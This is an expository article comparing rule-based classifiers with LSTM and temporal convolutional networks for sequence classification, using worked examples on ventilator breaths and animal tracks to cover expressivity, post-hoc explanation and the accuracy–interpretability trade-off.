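# Accuracy and explainability in sequence classification: rule-based models compared with LSTMs and temporal convolutional networks

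## Rules, LSTMs and temporal convolutional networks

Sequence classification means giving one label to a whole ordered series of measurements or events. The series might be the voltages of a heartbeat, a day of GPS positions or the log of a hospital stay, and the label might be a diagnosis, a species or an outcome. A rule-based model assigns the label using a small set of if-then conditions that a person can read. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and temporal convolutional networks (TCNs) are neural networks with thousands of learned numbers. They are called black-box models because a person cannot tell from those numbers why the network gave a particular label. They often score higher than rules, and researchers disagree about whether readability itself reduces accuracy or whether the difference comes from the features, data and tuning used for each model.

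A newborn on a ventilator sometimes tries to breathe in while the machine is still in its breathing-out phase, and the machine neither detects nor supports the attempt. Clinicians call this an ineffective effort. In *Comparing a rule-based decision tree to an LSTM network*, Oprea, Kannan and colleagues built both kinds of model to find these efforts in a sensor's airflow readings, taken 125 times a second.

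In a normal breath the outflow peaks and then falls steadily to zero, whereas in an ineffective effort it falls, often faster than usual, and then rises again as the remaining air leaves. The researchers used this difference to define two temporal features, numbers computed from a stretch of a sequence. One is the largest single rise after the peak, divided by the peak flow, and the other is the sum of all the rises. Suppose a breath is classed as ineffective if the largest rise exceeds a fifth of the peak and the rises add up to more than 2 units. An outflow of 10, 7, 4, 2, 0 contains no rise, so the breath is normal. An outflow of 10, 5, 2, 4, 5, 3, 0 has one rise, from 2 to 5. That rise is three tenths of the peak and the total is 3 units, so the breath is ineffective.

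A network takes the flow trace itself as input. At 125 measurements a second, a 1.44-second breath is a list of 180 flow values. An LSTM processes them one at a time, updates a vector of internal numbers at each step, and converts the last vector into a probability that the breath is ineffective. A TCN slides small filters along all 180 values and combines their outputs to estimate the same probability. Nobody specifies in advance that a rise in outflow matters. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labelled breaths, and the resulting computation may or may not resemble the clinicians' reason for each label.

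In general, a sequence is a table with T rows, one per time step, and F columns, one per quantity measured at each step. The learner receives many labelled tables and picks a function that should label new ones correctly. In the breath example, T is 180, F is 1 and there are two labels. Irakoze and Mitra (2026), in *Transformer-Based Wildlife Species Classification from Daily Movement Trajectories*, used up to 24 hourly rows per animal per day, ten columns for displacement, speed, heading, turning and time of day, and a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of seven African species. Where a collar had missed readings, they padded the table with zeros and added a mask marking the real rows. Forecasting is a different task because it outputs the next values of the series, not a label for the whole series.

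### Rule lists, rule sets and decision trees

A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements in which the first condition that holds determines the prediction. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, learned one from Titanic passenger records. It assigns adult men a survival probability of 21%. Of the other passengers, those in third class get 44%, those in first class 96%, and the rest 88%. Each rule applies only to passengers not covered by an earlier one, so the 44% applies only to women and children in third class.

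The rules in a rule set have no order, and the set gives a positive label if at least one of them holds. A decision tree tests one condition at each branching point and gives a label at each end point, or leaf. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule, so any tree can become a rule list. A tree of depth two has at most three tests and four leaves, and each breath passes through at most two of the tests.

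Rule-based models usually need features computed from the sequence first. A condition like "the flow at step 93 exceeds 4" would mean little for breaths of different lengths, in which the same event happens earlier or later. A person or program has to compute quantities such as the largest rise, and the quality of these features limits how well the model can perform.

Learning a tree then means choosing features and thresholds. Suppose three normal breaths have relative rises of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12, and three ineffective ones have 0.18, 0.30 and 0.41. A cut at 0.15, halfway between 0.12 and 0.18, separates them perfectly. Real classes overlap, so the standard procedure, CART (classification and regression trees), tries many cuts on every feature and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. It then repeats the search inside each group and afterwards prunes branches that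 add little. It never replaces an early cut that turned out badly.

That shortcut can reduce both accuracy and readability. Rudin and colleagues compare two trees for Monk 2, a small classic test problem. CART's tree had 16 leaves and 69.44% test accuracy. GOSDT, which searches for the tree with the best balance of training error and number of leaves, produced one with 9 leaves and 73.15% test accuracy. Finding the best tree is computationally hard, and in 2021 the leading methods could handle thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. So when a small tree scores badly, we can't tell from the score alone whether no tree of that size would do well or the search failed to find a good one.

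Letham and colleagues avoided greedy splitting in a different way. Their program first collects every short combination of conditions that holds for enough of the examples. It then explores possible lists by moving, adding or removing one rule at a time, favoring short lists. They divided continuous quantities in advance into ranges people find natural, such as ages 40 to 49. A doctor can remember these ranges more easily than a cut at 43.7, though they may fit the data less closely.

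### The LSTM

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each time step to the next. Training adjusts the weights using an error signal that travels backwards through every step. In the simplest recurrent networks, repeated multiplication tends to shrink this signal to almost nothing over long sequences, so the network learns little from early inputs.

The LSTM adds a separate memory, the cell state c, with a mostly additive update:

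cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and z is the candidate content that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state h. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory survives. The input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o how much of the memory shows in the new hidden state. Each gate is itself a small learned function, σ(W xₜ + R hₜ₋₁ + b), with its own weights W, R and b; the function σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. (Some versions also feed the cell state into the gates.)

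The forget gate controls how long the memory lasts. If it stays at 0.99, about 82% of a stored value remains after 20 steps. At 0.9, about 12% remains. Because the network recomputes the gate at every step, it can hold a value while little changes and clear it when something new happens. The original 1990s design had no forget gate. According to the review in *xLSTM* (2024), its additive cell update kept the error signal from vanishing. The forget gate, added later, let the network reset itself.

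In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) tested which parts of the network matter. They compared the standard design with eight variants, each changed in one respect and tuned separately, in 5,400 experiments on speech, handwriting and music. No variant significantly improved on the standard design. The forget gate and the squashing function on the output were the most critical parts.

Each equation is simple, but the trained network is hard to interpret. Irakoze and Mitra's LSTM has two layers of 64 units, which gives roughly 52,000 weights for ten input columns by the equations above. The entries of its memory are not labelled, and one entry may represent rising speed in some contexts and something else in others, because the matrices R make every unit's gates depend on all the other units in its layer at the previous step. Even a person who has all the weights has no stated reason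 why the network classified a track as a lion's.

### The temporal convolutional network

A TCN has no running memory. It computes each output from a fixed window of the past with filters, short lists of learned weights that it applies at every position. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, gave the design its common form. For a filter f of size k, the output at step s is

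F(s) = f(0)·x(s) + f(1)·x(s − d) + … + f(k − 1)·x(s − (k − 1)d)

The filter is causal, meaning it uses only present and past inputs. The number d is the dilation, the spacing between the inputs that the filter combines. A filter of size two with weights 1 and −1 and a dilation of 1 outputs the change since the previous step. If this filter is applied to the outflow after the peak and negative outputs are set to zero, the outputs add up to the total rise, which is one of the two features in the breathing rule. A TCN could learn this filter, but it may not.

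Dilation lets the network cover long stretches with few layers. Each layer extends the window by (k − 1)d steps. Bai and colleagues group the layers into residual blocks of two convolutions each and double d from one block to the next (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Each block adds its result to its input, so it has to learn only a correction, which makes deep stacks easier to train. With filters of size three, six blocks span 253 steps, enough for the 180 values of the breath. Without dilation, covering those 180 values would take 45 blocks.

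A TCN can process all positions of a sequence in parallel, while an LSTM must finish one step before starting the next. On a live signal, however, the LSTM needs to store only its current state, while the TCN needs a window of recent inputs. In the 2018 experiments, the TCN mostly scored higher than an LSTM of similar size. On images of digits fed in one pixel at a time (784 steps), it reached 99.0% accuracy, against 87.2% for the LSTM. But a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplified relative of the LSTM that also works step by step, reached 96.2% on the same test, so step-by-step processing is unlikely to explain most of the LSTM's shortfall. On one of the language tasks, a well-tuned LSTM beat the TCN.

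A first-layer filter can sometimes be read as a shape, like the rise detector above. Deeper layers are harder to read because they repeatedly combine the outputs of dozens of filters using more learned weights. The TCN that Stym-Popper, Rambour and colleagues (2026) used on medical signals in *TSPFN* has 64 filters per layer and 356,000 parameters.

### Readable models and explained models

The breathing rule is interpretable by design because it is the entire decision procedure, and a nurse can check both of its numbers against the trace. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. For rules, the usual constraint is a small number of conditions. A list of four hundred rules is too long to understand in practice, even though it has the form of an interpretable model.

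A post-hoc explanation adds a separate calculation after training and leaves the black box unchanged. Gradient methods compute how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Perturbation methods replace an input with a neutral value and measure how the output changes. Another approach fits a small rule-based model to the network's outputs; its fidelity is how often the two agree. For the breath, a gradient method might highlight the middle of the outflow, but the highlight would not show that the flow rose there or that a rise counts against the breath being normal. Oprea and colleagues added attention layers to their LSTM to produce such highlights. Users in a small study found the idea intuitive but did not always find individual explanations meaningful.

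Post-hoc methods also disagree with one another. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, trained several networks to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive-care stays. They used each explanation method to rank the inputs by importance, erased the top-ranked ones, retrained the network and measured how far its performance fell. A good ranking should make performance fall fast, which gives a low score on their summary measure. For the TCN, the best gradient method scored 0.581, hardly better than a random ranking at 0.605, while ArchDetect, a perturbation method, scored 0.446. For an LSTM with built-in attention, the attention weights scored 0.533, compared with 0.382 for ArchDetect and 0.669 for a random ranking. Because retraining produces a new network, the test measures which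 inputs carry information about the outcome, and only indirectly what the original network relied on. Still, a highlighted chart looks equally convincing whether or not the method behind it did better than chance.

Whether rules can match networks in accuracy matters more because post-hoc explanations of networks are not fully reliable. The claimed trade-off is that a classifier simple enough to read must usually be less accurate than the best one that is not. Rudin and colleagues deny that any scientific evidence supports such a general trade-off, although they grant that neural networks currently have an advantage on raw data, which they say includes time series.

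### Where the two networks stand in late 2026

LSTMs and TCNs are now common baselines in sensor and medical work. *LLM4EHR* (2026), for example, uses an LSTM as a baseline for predicting hospital outcomes. A rule-based model that matches an LSTM or TCN may not match the best black-box model available. Newer black-box models include transformers, which relate all time steps to one another directly, and models pretrained on large collections of other time series. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026), a paper on forecasting in intensive care, includes both older and newer types in its pool of 14 models, among them an LSTM, a GRU, several transformers and the pretrained Moirai and TiRex-2.

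The newer models do not always outperform LSTMs and TCNs. In Irakoze and Mitra's tests on tracking studies held out from training, the transformer recognised lions with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.85, against 0.79 for the TCN and 0.72 for the LSTM. For zebras, the TCN scored 0.87, the LSTM 0.86 and the transformer 0.82. Stym-Popper and colleagues gave each model only 100 labelled examples per task. On single heartbeats, their TCN had an AUROC (a ranking score on which guessing earns 50) of 90.1, against 91.3 for their pretrained model. On brain recordings made with eyes open or shut, the TCN scored only 54.9.

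Other models have largely replaced LSTMs and TCNs in general-purpose benchmarks. *TimEE* (2026) covers 128 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series, and its deep-learning baselines include neither an LSTM nor a TCN. Pretraining has not produced a clear winner in these benchmarks. In a comparison on 24 datasets in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the strongest pretrained model, Mantis, averaged 73.1% accuracy, below all three methods designed specifically for time-series classification.

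## What rules and sequence networks can express

Part of the accuracy gap between two models can come from what each can represent, regardless of the training data. If no rule that a model allows can separate two classes, more examples and better tuning won't remove the resulting error, which statisticians call approximation error. For a rule-based model, this error depends on which quantities the conditions can include and how the rules can combine them. LSTMs are also limited by the size of their memory, and TCNs by the length of their window.

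### A pattern in 100 time steps

Suppose each condition can test only one step of a 100-step sequence, as in "the value at step 37 exceeds 5". If a sequence should be labelled positive whenever the value exceeds 5 at one or more steps, the rule set needs 100 rules with one condition each, because each step needs its own condition. If the learner first computes the maximum of the sequence, it needs only the condition that the maximum exceeds 5.

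Order takes more rules to express. Suppose the label is positive if event A occurs at some step and event B at a later one. A rule on raw steps has to specify both positions, as in "A at step 12 and B at step 40". There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 such pairs in 100 steps and 499,500 in 1,000. A decision tree does no better, since at 100 steps it needs 5,049 tests to look for the first A and then, in a separate branch for each possible position of that A, for a later B. A learner would also need training examples for nearly every pair, because a sequence with A at step 12 and B at step 40 is no evidence for the rule about steps 13 and 41.

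Summary features can make a classification task impossible. If a model receives only the maximum of signal A and the maximum of signal B, a sequence in which A spikes before B can have the same two values as one in which B spikes before A. Any classifier, whether a rule list or a neural network, must then give both sequences the same label. If the two orders are equally common and have opposite labels, no model can get more than half of them right. In *Neural-symbolic temporal decision trees for multivariate time series classification*, Pagliarini, Scaboro and colleagues (2024) object that the usual practice of compressing a series into a table of features discards the order of events and hides local patterns. A better feature solves the problem, such as the time step of the last B spike minus that of the first A spike, which is positive exactly when some A spike comes before some B spike.

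### Temporal logic

Instead of adding a feature for each kind of order, a researcher can build order into the rule language. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines statements about single steps using "and", "or", "not" and two operators, "since" and "until". In the definition that Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) use in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, "φ until ψ" holds at a step if ψ holds at some later step and φ holds at every step in between. When φ is a statement that is always true, "until" reduces to "eventually", written F. The 4,950 rules then become one formula, evaluated from just before the first step:

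F(A ∧ F B)

The formula means that A occurs at some step and B occurs at a later step. It is the same for a sequence of 1,000 steps. A computer still has to search the positions, but a person only has to check one line.

LTL describes single steps, but many signals are easier to understand over intervals. Pagliarini and colleagues therefore use an interval logic, whose operators stand for the twelve ways two different intervals can relate, such as one overlapping, beginning or following the other. In their ten-step example, signal X runs 37, 40, 40, 39, 40, 36, 37, 36, 37, 38, and signal Y runs 120, 100, 90, 100, 100, 110, 120, 120, 130, 130. One rule requires an interval in which X never falls below 39, overlapped by a later interval in which Y averages at least 110. The later interval must also begin with a shorter interval in which X reaches 40. The rule holds because steps 2 to 5 meet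 the first condition on X, steps 4 to 9 overlap them with Y averaging 113, and X reaches 40 at step 5.

The choice of rule language alone can therefore create an accuracy gap. Two models may both count as interpretable by design, yet one may need thousands of rules for a pattern that the other can express in one line. A low score for a small decision tree trained on raw steps or crude summaries is weak evidence about the accuracy of rule-based models in general.

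### Automata and the problem of counting

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) handles order by moving between states as it reads. Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020) use DFAs as classifiers in *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*. They define a DFA by five parts: a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of input symbols, a table giving the next state for every state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. The label is positive if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Three states are enough for "A before B": no A so far, an A but no later B, and an A followed by a B. For a continuous signal, a person or program first has to turn the values into symbols such as "spike" and "no spike".

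Computer scientists call any set of sequences a language, and the languages that DFAs recognise are the regular languages. LTL can express only some of these, the star-free languages. Bergsträßer and colleagues give the sequences of As with even length as an example of a regular language that is not star-free. A DFA with two states recognises this language by switching state at every symbol, but no single LTL formula works for all lengths.

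Some patterns are not regular languages. One example is a label that is positive when A occurs more often than B. A DFA that computes this label must be in a different state after each number of As from 0 to 50. If it were in the same state after 20 As as after 30, then 20 Bs would take it to the same final state in both cases, even though 20 As and 20 Bs should be labelled negative and 30 As and 20 Bs positive. So a DFA needs at least 51 states for sequences of up to 100 steps and at least 501 for sequences of up to 1,000, and no fixed number is enough for every length.

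Rules on raw steps are far larger. Even if every step is either an A or a B, they have to list each of the roughly 10²⁹ sets of 51 steps out of 100 that might all be As. The table compares rule sizes for four patterns in sequences of 100 steps.

| Pattern | Rules on raw steps | One condition on a feature | LTL formula for all lengths | DFA states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A occurs somewhere | 100 | count of A is above 0 | F A | 2 |
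| A occurs before B | 4,950 | last B minus first A is above 0 | F(A ∧ F B) | 3 |
| A occurs an odd number of times | 2⁹⁹ | count of A is odd | none | 2 |
| A occurs more often than B | about 10²⁹ or more | count of A minus count of B is above 0 | none | at least 51, rising with length |

Every real dataset has a longest sequence, so in principle a large enough rule set or automaton always exists for it. In practice, there may be too many rules to read or learn. The feature column avoids this problem, but only if somebody knows which count to compute.

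### How an LSTM counts

An LSTM can hold the difference between the number of As and the number of Bs in a single entry of its cell state. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) gives the gate settings. The forget gate stays at 1, which keeps the old value. The input gate is 1 when an A or a B arrives and 0 for any other event. The candidate is +1 for an A and −1 for a B. On the sequence A, A, B, other, A, the entry takes the values 1, 2, 1, 1, 2. It ends above zero, so A occurred more often. Setting both gates to 0 resets the counter.

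A simple recurrent network cannot hold such a total, because the function tanh restricts its whole state to between −1 and 1 at every step. The GRU has the same problem because its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate, both inside that range. Weiss and colleagues concluded that, with finite precision and one update per input, the LSTM is strictly more powerful than the GRU and the simple tanh network. A simple network can count if it replaces tanh with ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, but such networks are hard to train. An LSTM whose input gate is tied to its forget gate can no longer keep an unlimited count in one entry.

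A theorem from the early 1990s shows that recurrent networks can compute anything a computer program can, if they have unlimited precision and time. The proof stores a stack of binary digits in a single number, and Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number could hold only about 15 of those digits.

*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) compares networks by how many different states their memory can be in after n inputs, assuming weights so large that every gate is fully open or fully shut. A simple network with k units has at most 2ᵏ states, however long the sequence. The GRU's limit is also constant, while the LSTM's number of states can grow in proportion to nᵏ. That is still too few to recognise many patterns. For example, under this assumption an LSTM cannot check whether the second half of a sequence is the mirror image of the first, because it would have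 to remember the entire first half, and the number of possible first halves grows exponentially with their length.

Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, extended this into a ranking of recurrent designs. They proved that no weighted finite-state machine (similar to a DFA, but with numbers on its transitions) can describe the LSTM's update, and showed that extra layers expand what a network can express. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) examined the abstract counting machines that the LSTM resembles. These machines can check whether a nested true-or-false expression is correctly formed but cannot evaluate it.

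### How the results depend on arithmetic

Some of these theorems appear to contradict each other. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, proved that finite-precision ReLU networks are exactly as powerful as DFAs, whereas Weiss and colleagues had concluded that they were more powerful. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, trace such conflicts to different assumptions about arithmetic. If every number has a fixed number of bits, a recurrent network, including an LSTM, has finitely many possible states and recognises only regular languages. Rounding also matters. They show that one family of recurrent models cannot track whether a count is even in ordinary floating-point arithmetic but can with unsigned integers. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent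 Models?* (2026) also treats recurrent models as finite-state, and finds that connecting one to an external tape-like memory lets it recognise non-regular languages, while connecting it to a finite-state tool does not.

The sequences considered here are far too short to reach the fixed-bit limit: a ventilator breath has about 180 measurements, while a counter that adds 1 at a time in standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps increasing until 2²⁴ (16,777,216), where adding 1 rounds back to 2²⁴.

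An LSTM's practical advantage over a small DFA is that it can represent many more states with a modest set of numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a recurrent network whose state is D numbers of k bits each corresponds to a DFA with 2ᵏᴰ states. The LSTM that Irakoze and Mitra trained on animal tracks carries 256 numbers from one step to the next, two for each of its 128 units. At 32 bits per number, the corresponding DFA has 2⁸¹⁹² states, a 2,467-digit number. Most of those states may never occur on real tracks, and many may lead to the same label, so a much smaller DFA could behave almost identically on the data.

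### What trained networks learn

The gate settings for counting exist, but training may not find them. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to recognise sequences of n As followed by n Bs, using values of n up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to n = 256, after which it began to reject correct sequences and accept ones with an extra B. The GRU failed within the training range, accepting an extra B once n passed 38. On 1,000 random test sequences, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

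The LSTM drifted because its gates never closed or opened completely. If an A adds 0.99 to the counter and a B removes only 0.98, then 100 of each leave the counter at 1 instead of 0. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) confirms that an LSTM with weights set by hand can recognise this language exactly.

*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reported that LSTMs with a single memory cell can learn to match brackets perfectly, but this result was similarly corrected by later work. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten such LSTMs on bracket sequences of up to 50 symbols to determine, after each symbol, whether every open bracket had been closed. Accuracy was still almost perfect on sequences of 52 to 100 symbols. On sequences of 1,000 symbols,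 none of the ten got any sequence entirely right, and the first mistake came on average around step 917. Longer training didn't fix this. However, such a slow drift would hardly affect a classifier used on sequences about as long as its training examples.

Merrill trained networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in sequences of n As, n Bs and a final C, with n up to 1,000, and tested them with n between 2,000 and 2,200. In theory, the simple network and the GRU should have failed, but they and the LSTM all reached at least 99.9% accuracy. When he added a little random noise to their memory at each step, accuracy fell to 49.9% for the simple network and 53.9% for the GRU but stayed at 99.9% for the LSTM. The simple network and the GRU had apparently encoded the count in fine differences between numbers, which works only without noise. Sensor data usually contain noise, although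 noise in the inputs is not quite the same as noise in the memory.

The closest test of "A more often than B" comes from Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. They trained classifiers of about 64,000 parameters on 10,000 sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 500. In deciding whether a sequence had more 1s than 0s, the best LSTM was right every time and the best simple network 95% of the time. Averaged over repeated runs, the LSTM was right 95% of the time and the simple network 90%. The simple network was about five percentage points less accurate, although theory describes its limit as absolute.

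The same experiments include regular patterns on which a short rule beats the networks. A two-state DFA determines without error whether the number of 1s is odd. The LSTMs averaged 90% on this task and the simple networks 71%, although the best runs of both reached 100%. Another task was to check a claimed final position after a series of moves around a ring of five positions, and no network scored above 93% on it. A person who knows these rules can write them down exactly, while the networks had to learn them from examples. A pattern's place in the formal hierarchy therefore does not reliably predict which kind of model will score higher on it.

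### The reach of a TCN

A TCN's window limits what it can express. With filters of width 3, each convolution lengthens the window by twice its dilation. With one convolution per block and dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the window is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 steps long, including the current step. With two convolutions per block, as in the common design by Bai and colleagues, it is 61 steps long.

In the 100-step example, the final output of the 61-step network depends only on steps 40 to 100. Suppose the classifier uses only that output, and A occurs at step 10 and B at step 90. Deleting A would not change the result, so the network cannot recognise "A before B" here, however much data it trains on. Adding a fifth block with a dilation of 16 extends the reach to 125 steps, enough to cover the whole sequence. For Irakoze and Mitra's animal tracks, a reach of 31 covers a day of hourly positions,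 and a reach of 61 covers a day's 48 half-hourly positions.

Convolutional classifiers often combine the outputs from all positions by keeping each filter's largest value. The result draws on the whole sequence but does not connect distant events. Merrill proved that a one-layer convolutional network of this type cannot recognise the sequences that contain exactly one B among As. If two Bs are farther apart than the window, no window contains both. Each filter then produces the same largest value as it would for a single B, so the network wrongly accepts the sequence. A DFA needs only three states for this pattern: no B, one B, and more than one.

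The same reasoning applies to order. Suppose a 1,000-step sequence has A at step 300 and B at step 700, and every other step has the same value. With a 61-step reach, swapping A and B leaves the sequence with the same set of windows, so the largest outputs are also the same. Averaging the outputs instead of keeping the largest doesn't help with order, but it makes counting possible. A filter that gives +1 for an A and −1 for a B has a positive average exactly when A occurs more often.

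### Whether expressive rules stay readable

A richer rule language may still not close the gap in a useful way. If every fixed-precision recurrent network has an equivalent DFA, it also has an equivalent set of rules, but nobody can read an automaton with 2⁸¹⁹² states. More compact notations may be harder to analyse. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that an LTL formula can be exponentially shorter than the smallest equivalent automaton, and that this makes basic questions about the formula harder to answer, such as whether any sequence satisfies it. They also prove that every fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent LTL formula. For some transformers, however, even the shortest such formula is exponentially larger than the network.

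Small automata can also be hard to read. Shvo and colleagues cap the number of states, mainly to prevent overfitting. One of their DFAs uses a person's path through an office to detect whether they are heading for a particular place. Software can translate the diagram into a regular expression, a compact notation for sets of sequences, but they concede that the expression is "only decipherable to a subset of computer scientists". Their plain-English version still contains three exclusions and a loop that repeats any number of times. They left user tests to later work.

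Well-chosen features keep rules short. The rule for ineffective breaths needs only two thresholds because its features already summarize the entire outflow. A rule for "more As than Bs" needs only one condition if the learner has both counts. Pagliarini and colleagues prefer simple functions such as the minimum and maximum because these produce rules that people can state in ordinary words.

Networks benefit from such features too. Irakoze and Mitra computed speed, direction and turning angle from the displacements their models already received, and report a 43% improvement in balanced accuracy. These features added almost no information, but the network no longer had to learn to calculate them.

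Features only help if somebody knows what to compute. Clinicians could describe how the outflow of an ineffective breath differs from normal, but there may be no comparable description of a lion's daily movements. A readable rule can also depend on features that are hard to explain. For recordings of coughs and breathing, Pagliarini and colleagues suggest using a trained network to detect sounds such as wheezes and crackles, and temporal logic to describe how these sounds overlap and follow one another. "A wheeze overlaps a crackle" is a short, readable rule, but a doctor who doubts that the sound was a wheeze has to examine how the network detected it.

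## When restricting a learner to rules costs accuracy

Even if a rule language can express the right pattern, the learner has to find it from a limited number of examples, and a neural network has to search a much larger set of functions with the same examples. Restricting a learner to rules can therefore lower accuracy if no short rule comes close to the best function, or raise it if there is too little data to train the network well.

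### Interpretability as a restriction on the learner

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) formalises the comparison between restricted and unrestricted learners without defining interpretability. It starts with a class H of classifiers and assumes that somebody can judge each one interpretable or not, without looking at the training data. The interpretable ones form a smaller class, H′. If H contains all decision trees, for example, H′ might contain only those up to depth three. The learner picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the training examples (empirical risk minimisation), once from all of H and once from H′ alone.

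Write R(h) for the probability that a classifier h mislabels a new example, R* for the error of the best possible classifier of any kind, and min R(H) for the lowest error in the class H. The excess error of the learned classifier ĥ then has two parts:

R(ĥ) − R* = [min R(H) − R*] + [R(ĥ) − min R(H)]

The first bracket is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. (Dziugaite and colleagues include R* in the approximation error. It is the same for both classes, so this does not affect the comparison.)

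Moving from H to H′ can never reduce the approximation error, because every classifier in H′ is also in H. It often reduces the estimation error, because a smaller class contains fewer classifiers that fit the training examples by luck. This gives

accuracy gap = rise in approximation error − fall in estimation error

The VC dimension of a class is a standard measure of how easily it fits by luck. It is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rule "ineffective if the largest rise exceeds t", where the learner chooses t, can give a single breath either label. But if two breaths have different rises, no t makes the one with the smaller rise ineffective and the other normal, so the VC dimension is 1. With m training examples, the estimation error is at most of the order of √(VC dimension / m), so four times as many examples halve this limit.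 The actual error can be much lower, because the limit has to hold for every possible distribution of data.

If there are far more examples than the VC dimension of H, both estimation errors are small, and the accuracy gap is roughly the increase in approximation error from restricting H to interpretable classifiers. This gap is near zero if some interpretable classifier is almost as good as the best in H. Otherwise, more data will not close it. With fewer examples, the classifier learned from the interpretable class can be more accurate than the one learned from H.

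A hypothetical example shows how the result can change. Suppose the best possible classifier has an error of 4%, the best rule set 10% and the best network 5%, so the approximation error is 6 points for the rules and 1 point for the network. Suppose also that the estimation error is 40/√m points for the rules and 200/√m points for the network.

| Training examples | Error of the rules | Error of the network | Accuracy gap |
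|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 25% | −11 points |
| 400 | 12% | 15% | −3 points |
| 1,024 | 11.25% | 11.25% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10.4% | 7% | +3.4 points |
| no limit | 10% | 5% | +5 points |

The rules are 11 points more accurate with 100 examples and 3.4 points less accurate with 10,000, although neither class has changed. A comparison at a single dataset size gives only one row of such a table. Learning curves, such as those for ventilator breaths in the section on medical sensor signals, plot accuracy against the number of training examples and can show where one method overtakes the other.

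The model is limited for sequences because rules have the higher approximation error only if the network's class contains them. For example, a TCN with a 61-step window cannot reproduce a rule about two events 80 steps apart, so the rules could have both lower approximation error and lower estimation error.

### Fast learning and hard searches

A large class does not always need more data than a small one. If the best classifier in a class makes almost no errors, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class (the VC dimension or a similar measure) and m is the number of training examples. Suppose a network class with a capacity of 100 contains a nearly perfect classifier, and a rule class with a capacity of 4 does not. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the limit on estimation error is 100/10,000, or 1 point, for the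 network and √(4/10,000), or 2 points, for the rules. The network's approximation error is lower too. So if the labels are clean and the network can represent the pattern, a small dataset need not favor the rules.

Rules can also be harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a set of three rules, each requiring several yes-or-no conditions to be true at once. Even if such a set labels every example correctly, no algorithm can reliably find a good three-rule set in a reasonable time as the number of conditions grows, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

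The problem becomes manageable if the learner is allowed to output a different kind of formula. The rule set "(a and b) or (c and d) or e" is equivalent to "(a or c or e) and (a or d or e) and (b or c or e) and (b or d or e)". The learner can therefore create a new feature for every possible "or" clause and look for clauses that hold in all the positive examples. With 20 original features, there are 64,000 new ones. The resulting formula can label sequences just as accurately, but it may contain too many clauses for a person to read, and it takes more examples to learn.

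A rule-based model's error can therefore include a third kind, optimisation error, which is the difference between the training error the search reached and the lowest training error any model in the class could achieve. Greedy tree learners such as CART are prone to it.

### Breiman, Hoadley and Rudin

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, contrasted statisticians who assume a particular process generated the data with those who treat the process as unknown and use algorithms to predict. He favored the algorithms but thought they had a drawback he called the Occam dilemma, that accuracy "generally requires more complex prediction methods". He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His own random forests, which combine many trees, predicted better, but he conceded that doctors could not interpret a black box of fifty trees.

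Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit-scoring models at the company Fair, Isaac, disagreed with Breiman in a published comment. Rudin (2025) quotes the exchange in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Hoadley found that all models with between 27 and 36 applicant characteristics did equally well on the test sample. He then added adjustments for overlapping groups of applicants, but none improved on the single scorecard. A colleague had earlier trained a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it. Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's algorithm was an exception.

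One company's dataset isn't enough to tell whether the case was typical. A scorecard also isn't quite a rule-based model, because it adds up points for each characteristic. A person can check each item but has to combine about thirty of them.

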